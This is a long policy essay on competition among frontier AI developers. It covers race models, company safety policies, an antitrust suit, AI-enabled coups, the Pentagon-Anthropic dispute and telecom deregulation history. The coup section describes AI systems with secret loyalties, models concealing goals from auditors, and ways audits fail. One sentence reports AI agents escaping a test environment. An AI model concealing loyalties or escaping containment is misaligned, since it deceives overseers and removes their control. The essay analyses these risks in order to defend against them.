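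A bigger change comes from letting companies watch each other and react. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, with the firms' top speed set at 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The result depends on *λ*, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

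| Danger of racing | Possible outcome |
|---|---|
| *λ* below *(1 − g)(α − β)* | Firms race, and cannot sustain a safe pace |
| *λ* between the two limits | Either racing or a safe pace can persist |
| *λ* above *(1 − g)α* | A safe pace can persist, and constant racing cannot |

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up little growth. Between the two limits, selfish companies can restrain themselves without any law, but they can also get stuck in a race that both would like to leave.

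Openness helps in this model, unlike in the older one. Firms keep holding back because each expects its rival to start racing if it cheats, and that threat works only if the rival can find out. Suppose a company can hide a new AI model for six months while safety research moves at half the top speed. By the time its rival finds out, the cheater has a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who watch internal research could shorten the delay. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, and nobody can punish them later.

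Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much more pessimistic about acting alone. Gan models three laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. In the main scenario, they spend half and take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming research to AI that surpasses top human experts. A rule that maximized their joint profits would extend this to 69 months.

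| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 81% |
| Three laboratories, one of which slows down | 57% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 6% |

When one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. This achieves 27 percent of the common rule's benefit, far less than the three quarters in the two-team example. Only one of the three laboratories is restrained, and all three laboratories' models add to the danger, whoever wins.

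The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. When Gan assumes 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, still a large improvement. However, the rule is extreme, leaving 0.06 percent of compute for capability research. If it could delay the final stage by at most a year, it would reduce the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

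Gan also describes a way to end the race without reducing the number of companies. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This would require much more openness than releasing a model's weights months after training it. Companies would have an incentive to keep their best ideas secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

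An experiment with people adds some evidence to the mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is very different from a company with lawyers and a board, but the result is a reason for caution about policies meant to widen a lead, since a rival that falls further behind may take more risks to catch up.

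### What the companies' own policies say

In theoretical models of competition between AI companies, a company's safety depends on its rivals' safety. Several frontier developers have published policies describing which dangers they test for and what they will do if an AI model proves dangerous. Some now acknowledge this dependence in their policies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the last one ties its minimum safeguards to those of the least careful rival. The April 2025 version also removed persuasion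 from the list of dangers the framework tracks.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 includes a broader condition, that Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It explains that some precautions do society little good unless all the relevant developers take them. That reasoning is sound for model theft, since a thief can target the least secure company, but weaker for a danger that comes mainly from one company's own model.

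Anthropic's policy changed most. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model to need its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against some employees who might steal a model.

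In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its competitors continued. Its new policy separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It would still delay development if it believed it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This position closely resembles that of the strongest team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the team is only as careful as its lead allows.

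These texts are good evidence that companies take their rivals into account, but weaker evidence that safety work declined, because a company can promise less and do more. Some of the old commitments were also vague or impractical, and companies might have revised them even without competition. But a promise that a company can drop when a rival does worse protects the public least when competition is most intense.

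Employees described the same pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

### Amodei asks for a waiver

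On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that the leading companies slow down so that safety research could catch up. He thought competition law might be an obstacle. He believed officials could stay out of the companies' discussions if they granted "a narrow waiver" for some talks about safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

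Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also welcomed federal safety requirements, but he disagreed about the waiver, writing that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

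Both could be right, because they were partly discussing different things. When two companies share a method for stopping AI agents from escaping a test, they usually don't restrict competition. An agreement about how fast each will train its next model is much riskier, because it limits what they offer customers.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's appeal for an exemption a ruse and proposed ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic was winning. A slowdown that applied equally to all the leaders would preserve their order, which suits whoever is first. But outsiders could catch up, so the leaders would also have a motive to seek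 rules against them.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On September 29 he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains the companies' promise to hire auditors. It also calls for internal controls, teams to check those controls and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

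The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Audits might still make companies spend more on safety. If every company raised the share of its compute used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though they would also race faster.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The subscribers sued on September 18 in federal court in Northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's answer, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

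The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels and monopolies, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs argue that consumers are harmed when the chief rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce." They accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask Congress for regulation. OpenAI had slowed down on its own by late September, when Fortune reported that it was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a test environment.

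The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, alleging that competitors behaved alike has not been enough. Three executives who praise a competitor's essay may agree with its author without having promised anything. But an agreement doesn't have to be secret or written down, and an executive who publicly says their company would slow down if others did is close to making an offer.

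Harm may be equally hard to prove. In its assessment, METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up that autumn. Gan notes that a real slowdown could also leave more compute for serving customers. A monthly subscriber might then get faster service today but a weaker model next year than they would have had otherwise.

If the plaintiffs could prove an agreement and harm, safety would be a weaker defense than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule against competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that bidding would produce cheap, dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could reply that they were developing a technical standard, not suppressing competition. American courts are more tolerant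 of joint standards, which they judge by weighing the benefits against the harms. An agreement on how to test models fits the description of a technical standard better than an agreement to limit the pace of development.

### How competition law cuts both ways

The Sherman Act also forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means, and merger law can stop rivals from combining. These rules are among the few existing checks on an AI company that tries to buy or exclude its competitors. But they also keep more companies competing, which the race models usually associate with more danger, and they make it risky for those companies to agree on the restraint that would reduce that danger.

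In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see what the other is doing and would retaliate if it cheated. A price cartel works the same way, so competition authorities distrust the exchange of confidential plans between rivals, whereas the model supports openness about unpublished research. An independent evaluator could reduce this conflict by checking each company's work and publishing only what safety requires, without passing on prices, customers or release dates.

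A waiver from the Justice Department might not protect the companies, since private plaintiffs can sue even when the government chooses not to. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. Constantin points out that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for an equivalent waiver.

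Any antitrust exemption could protect a cartel. Companies allowed to discuss the pace of research could easily begin to discuss which products to delay or which open-weight rival to exclude. A narrow exemption would need an official at the meetings, published minutes and an early expiry date. Even with these safeguards, the leading companies would still decide how much competition there is.

A law that set the same safety duties or pace for every frontier developer would avoid most of this problem. Companies generally don't break antitrust law by obeying a statute, and they may lobby for one together. A law would also remove the temptation to cheat on a voluntary promise. Deregulation takes away this lawful way to slow down together, leaving each company to race, slow down alone, or make a private agreement that its customers can challenge in court.

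## How a lead in AI could become power over a country

A company or government that wins the AI race still has to get other people to obey it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The authors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

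Their argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and about robots that could replace soldiers. Nothing like that existed in April 2025. AI has since become much better at hacking, but no army has replaced its soldiers with machines, so the argument is still a forecast.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to guard the palace, collect taxes and run the power stations, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn a journalist. People often cooperate with a seizure of power anyway, as they did in more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies because most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

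Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has a 50 percent chance of agreeing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If ten copies of one AI model command the same units, they will probably all respond to the order in the same way, so the chance is close to 50 percent. One in a thousand is too low for real commanders, because they watch one another and a coup that seems to be succeeding gains supporters quickly, but the plotter still has to persuade people who might refuse.

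This could matter even if an army were only partly automated. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

AI could also weaken the public's power over its rulers in peacetime. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs them to work and prosper, while rulers of countries rich in oil or minerals are often less accountable to the public. Forethought suggests that revenue from AI companies could similarly reduce accountability. Strikes would lose much of their effect if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

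### Three ways to do without them

A leader could openly demand AI that obeys them. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want weapons that follow orders, and in a crisis the military might deploy them before anyone has decided how they should respond to illegal orders. A company's managers might also reject any ethical limit beyond the law because it would slow the work.

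Training AI to obey the law would help in clear cases. But in a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may disagree about what the law is. If every military AI system deferred to a court, the judges could stage a coup. Today, soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but a machine that always deferred to the court would obey it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have no complete solution, but they recommend testing systems on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before anyone deploys them.

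AI could also have a hidden loyalty, serving its institution in most respects while secretly working for someone else. The authors worry most that executives at a leading AI company could build in such a loyalty, especially once AI does most of the development and few employees are left to notice. Researchers have built simple demonstrations of models that conceal their goals. In 2025 such deception was easy to discover, but auditors might miss more sophisticated deception if their AI were weaker than the developer's or they could not examine the training data.

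The remaining danger is that a few people will have exclusive access to AI much more capable than everyone else's. Rising costs, faster research or a government-led merger could reduce the number of leading developers. Within a company, managers might withhold dangerous capabilities from most of the staff but let the chief executive use them. Once AI can do the research, the company may not need to give staff access at all.

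These dangers reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors and ask the AI for expert advice on getting obedient systems into the army.

### Which rules would obstruct a coup

The useful rules depend on how the plotters try to take power. This table is based on Forethought's recommendations.

| Route to power | Rule that would obstruct it |
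|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one person | Split control among several officers, and require joint approval for large operations |
| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | Audit it independently, and buy from several developers |
| Plotters hack military AI | Use the best cyber AI to secure critical systems before sharing it widely |
| Plotters secretly build weapons | Put AI weapons research and adaptable robot factories under the oversight of several public bodies |
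| An elected leader gradually removes checks | Forbid partisan use of government AI, and share strategic AI widely |

Most of these rules bind governments and armies. A legislature could repeal every safety duty on AI companies without changing these rules. It could also pass a very strict licensing law and still leave the president in sole command of an automated army.

Company rules matter most for hidden loyalties and exclusive access. Outsiders can't object to an unreleased model if they don't know what it can do, so a developer should disclose the abilities of the models it uses internally, how much compute it gives to each project and how it has instructed its models to behave. Whistleblower protection helps as long as the developer still has employees who could report misconduct. California's SB 53 covers part of this, but a bloodless seizure of power might not meet its definition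 of a catastrophe, which depends on casualties and property damage.

Several other rules in the deregulation debate have almost no bearing on coups. Bias audits of hiring software, summaries of training data and the EU's requirement to train staff about AI may be worth having for other reasons, but repealing them would not bring anyone closer to unilateral dominance. Labels on AI-generated content might slightly hinder a propaganda campaign.

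Buying from several suppliers is more complicated than it sounds. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance of delivering weapons that would secretly obey a plotter.

| Suppliers | How many must be compromised for a coup | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | Any 1 | 14% |
| 3 | At least 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | All 3 | 0.01% |

If one supplier's weapons are enough for a coup, adding suppliers makes the army less safe because there are more of them to compromise. The rule works only if no supplier provides enough of the force to take over alone. The suppliers also need to use different underlying AI models. If three weapons makers all rely on one developer's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could spread to all their products, and the chance goes back to about 5 percent.

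A determined ruler could abolish many of these safeguards while taking power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that many plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. They also argue that powerful people who don't know which of them will get that chance have good reason to agree on limits now. A president who already expects to control the best AI has less reason to agree.

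### When oversight gives control to the government

Opponents of regulation can object that oversight gives officials more control over AI, and that officials are among the people most able to stage a coup. An agency that could block a model could demand special access to it in return for approval. It could also punish a developer that supported the opposition. National security secrecy would make either abuse hard to discover.

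The objection is strongest against proposals to merge frontier development into one government project, like the Manhattan Project. Forethought lists several ways this could make a coup easier. Nobody outside the project would have good enough AI to check its systems for hidden loyalties. Without competitors for customers, the project would have less reason to share its best models. The army and the civil service would also depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could affect all the AI they used.

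A merged project could still reduce other dangers by ending the domestic race and better protecting its models from foreign theft. The authors would accept one only if it were necessary to reduce those dangers. Courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries would then have to oversee it, and several companies should be able to sell access to its models.

The objection applies to some rules more than others. Requiring a developer to report its test results only to the president's staff gives one office an advantage over everyone else, while requiring it to publish them also informs journalists, rival companies and opposition politicians. The White House's voluntary testing framework, which had secret criteria, was closer to the first arrangement.

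### The Defense Department against Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly over who could set limits on military AI. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By early 2026 the company's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

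In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them.

Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) points out that Anthropic's terms would keep a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. That person could refuse an illegal order. As models improve, reliability will become a weaker reason for the restriction, but the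 danger of an army that never refuses an order will grow.

The Defense Department held that the elected government should decide how to fight, within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

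Nobody elected Anthropic, so this is also a serious argument about concentrated power. But Anthropic apparently couldn't have switched Claude off during an operation, which weakens the argument. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it to the military, or see what the military asked it. Its only power came from the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

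#### The sanctions

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products an adversary might sabotage. Hegseth said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

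Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even unrelated business. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

Emil Michael, a department official, then wrote a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later, after Hegseth had formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

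#### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two different procurement laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers sabotage of national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | Blocked the sanctions in March | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
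| Main decision | Ruled for Anthropic on August 27 | Ruled for the department, 2–1, on September 25 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism, without a fair process | The department could reasonably consider Claude unreliable for military operations |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic, though the department remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

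The appeals court gave the department far more deference. It refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority later held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute were enough to justify excluding it, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

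Henderson's reading seems to fit the purpose of a sabotage law better, because a saboteur hides its actions and Anthropic put its limits in a contract. The majority's approach also has few obvious boundaries. During oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every large AI model, so under that approach the government could exclude almost any AI company that disagreed with it about a contract.

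Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

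For now, the department can exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law. The California decision against the wider sanctions was still in effect in September, according to ABC News.

#### Who had the power

The government was clearly stronger than Anthropic, but it could not do whatever it wanted. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The company could survive that loss, but a smaller one might have given in before any judge heard the case.

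Anthropic's lead in AI technology gave the company some bargaining power. In April, while the department was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model.

The government's access to other suppliers probably mattered more. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that military records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show close dealings with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. This competition keeps any one company from dictating terms to the military. It also means that Anthropic's refusal could not stop the government from using a competitor's AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

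Forethought had recommended contracts that give both sides bargaining power, including a veto over especially dangerous uses. The dispute suggests such contracts are a weak safeguard when the government can threaten one supplier and hire another. A law on government use of AI would bind the government whichever company it chose, and Congress could pass one without adding rules for private AI developers.

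The administration wanted fewer rules for AI companies in general, but in this dispute it used its purchasing power to control what one of them could refuse. A company may therefore face less regulation and still lose independence from the state.

### From one country to the rest of the world

Someone who controls the leading country's army does not automatically control other countries, which have their own armies. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. That is a much higher standard than having the best model or even the best army.

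Bostrom thinks the outcome depends heavily on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader could complete the transition before anyone else has properly started it. If it takes decades, rivals will have time to copy, buy or steal the technology. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible. The leader must also be willing to use its advantage, and a cautious or divided government might hold back.

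Bostrom's comparison concerns the AI itself, but conquest may also require factories. A country's head start in putting a new weapon into service is roughly

*rival's lag in AI + rival's building time − leader's building time.*

Suppose the United States can design a weapon six months before China but needs eighteen months to build enough units. If China can build them in twelve months, both countries finish at the same time. If China also needs eighteen months, the United States finishes six months earlier, but China may notice the buildup and react during the eighteen months it takes.

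Cyberattacks need no factories, so a lead in AI could become useful for them much sooner. But to overpower a rival with nuclear weapons, the leader would have to stop nearly all of those weapons, including any on submarines, because the few it missed could destroy its largest cities. A leader several months ahead could win many smaller contests and still be far from able to do that.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

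In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage a state that makes an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance through AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

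A worried state could begin with spying and covert interference in a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers. Knowing this, the leader would have less reason to try for dominance. To make escalation less dangerous, the authors suggest that governments communicate clearly about how they would respond and keep large data centers away from cities. They combine deterrence with chip controls and security measures to keep powerful AI from terrorists.

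Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, which is usually easy to recognize. Sabotage has to happen before a rival's AI becomes decisive, and nobody knows exactly when that will be. Satellites can spot new data centers but not better training methods. A government relying on poor intelligence might attack too late, or start a war over a project that was never going to succeed. Sabotage might also delay a rival's project by only a few months.

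The proposal is most convincing as a reason to doubt that any country could win unopposed. If rivals would attack before a lead became decisive, a country that gives up safety rules in the hope of permanent dominance may take on the risks without achieving that dominance, though it could still gain an ordinary economic or military advantage.

The rules that matter between countries differ from those that matter in a domestic coup. Inspections of the largest data centers could reassure a rival that nobody was close to a decisive advantage, whereas a safety report with the important parts redacted would do little. Chip controls affect how far behind the rival is. Buying AI from several suppliers may protect a country from its own army, but it does not protect neighboring countries. Security measures that prevent the theft of a model may also make sabotage harder, but the deterrent depends on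 sabotage being possible.

### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they think changes in people and organizations, more than technical capability, will determine how fast the effects arrive. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

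If they are right, most routes to a coup would take longer than they seem to. An army would have to buy and test autonomous weapons, rewrite its procedures and learn to trust the weapons. Taking over a country is also a very open-ended task. Plotters can't practice it thousands of times, and success depends on how frightened or defiant millions of people are.

The dispute with Anthropic offers evidence on both sides. Leaders can change who controls a technology much faster than an institution can learn to use it well. The Defense Department vetted the company for eighteen months before clearing it for top secret work. But Hegseth needed only a January memorandum to require an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts, and agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's order.

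Slow adoption of AI by institutions therefore protects well against coups that depend on automated armies and civil services. It protects much less against a small group that secretly has far better hacking tools than anyone else, since such a group can attack institutions that haven't changed. Competition may also push armies to automate faster, as it pushes AI companies to move faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, and securing government computers before such hacking tools exist would be a good way to build it.

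### Open models and rival companies

Many supporters of lighter regulation think the best protection against dominance is to let many people have powerful AI. If citizens, opposition parties and foreign governments can all download a good model, no ruler has a monopoly on expert advice, propaganda or cyber defense. Rival companies can also test one another's products and expose a competitor that behaves suspiciously. Part of the market already works this way, since Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

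Forethought largely agrees about exclusive access and recommends making AI that is good at strategy and ordinary intellectual work public wherever possible. It would share cyber tools first with the people who protect critical systems, and let auditors and a company's own employees use the company's best AI for research. It would keep military capabilities secret but have several public bodies oversee them.

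Someone who downloads a model still can't match a government or a large AI company, because running millions of copies takes an enormous number of chips. Open models also offer little protection against an army that openly obeys one person. They could even make such an army easier to build, since a government using an open model doesn't need the consent of a supplier like Anthropic.

Rival companies are a better check on hidden loyalties if they have similar technical ability. An auditor using one leading developer's AI might find a problem in another's, and an army could have systems from different developers monitor each other. Both methods become unreliable if one developer gets far ahead. They also require the government to let outsiders examine its systems, and competition between AI companies can't force it to do that.

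## The analogy with telephone and internet deregulation

Rival AI companies can check one another only while there are several of them. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it was deciding how to regulate telephone monopolies and a new commercial internet. Supporters of light AI regulation credit the choices of that decade with making American companies the leaders in digital technology, while critics reply that a few of those companies came to dominate it.

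### What the government chose

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke it up. It kept the long-distance business, and seven regional companies, the Baby Bells, took over its local monopolies. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 allowed the Baby Bells to sell long-distance service in their own regions once they had opened their local networks to competitors. The act also barred states from keeping new telephone companies out and removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own.

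The act added rules as well as removing them. It required the Bells to connect calls to and from their rivals' networks, and to rent out parts of their own networks at prices based on a cost formula. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service and broadcasting, wrote the detailed rules. Three of its main orders came to 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes, according to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “The Telecommunications Act of 1996”* (2026). Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks these rules helped lawyers more than the public. He recalls a telecom lawyer predicting that work on one of the orders would pay for the lawyer's children to go to college.

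Section 230, a short provision in the same law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users write. Brown (2026), in *Does Section 230 Protect AI?*, gives the example of a defamatory Facebook post, for which the writer is responsible but Facebook's owner, Meta, is not.

In its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, published in July 1997, the Clinton administration asked governments to take "a non-regulatory, market-oriented approach" to online business. The framework still allowed rules to ensure competition, protect privacy and prevent fraud. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow its principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997), but Congress never enacted the framework.

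### The case that light rules built the industry

Thierer calls this approach permissionless innovation. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023), he compares it to treating a new technology as innocent until proven guilty. A company may launch a product without asking permission, and courts and regulators deal with any harm afterwards. Under the opposite approach, the precautionary principle, the company must first show that the product is safe.

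Thierer, in *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, reports that the American digital economy employed 8.9 million people in 2022 and had a gross output of more than $4 trillion. Those figures don't explain why the industry grew. Turnover among the most valuable companies is better evidence for his view. None of the ten most valuable public companies of 1990, a list headed by IBM and Exxon, was still in the top ten in January 2026. Three of the companies that replaced these much older firms, Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon and Meta, began as startups between 1994 and 2004 and entered the market without a license.

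Politicians have applied the argument to AI. Senator Ted Cruz said in May 2025 that he would model his proposed AI sandbox on the approach Congress and Clinton took in the early days of the internet. Thierer quotes Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, warning that the United States would become uncompetitive if it chose to "regulate like Europe or California regulates".

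The 1996 act has also become a precedent for overriding state AI laws. *Beyond Preemption*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), explored the parallel. The firm's founders helped fund the campaign for a federal override. But in 1996 Congress combined preemption with a detailed federal regime, which the 2025 moratorium lacked. Thierer's other precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, is closer. It stopped states from adopting certain taxes on internet access and online sales, and it created no federal tax in their place. But it was much narrower than a ban on enforcing most state laws about AI.

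### Openness, then concentration

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, accepts the first half of this history. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he writes that Google and Facebook beat established companies because open standards let them build better products and open networks let them reach users. Once they were large, they bought other companies, favored their own services and made it harder for newcomers to do the same. Wheeler concludes that "scale won" in the thirty years since the act. Google, Meta and Microsoft all give money to Brookings, so the article criticizes some of its publisher's donors.

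#### Radio

Radio is the simplest test because Congress removed a specific limit and the FCC collected data on what followed. The old national limit was 20 AM and 20 FM stations, according to *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation* (2017). The table combines FCC data from the Congressional Research Service's *The FCC’s 10 Commissioned Economic Research Studies on Media Ownership* and Radio World's *Radio Since 1996* (2007).

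| | 1996 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial stations | About 10,260 | 10,956 |
| Owners | 5,133 | 3,121 |
| Stations of the largest owner | 62 | 1,134 |
| Largest owner's share of all stations | 0.6% | 10% |
| Average number of formats in a local market | About 10 | About 10 |

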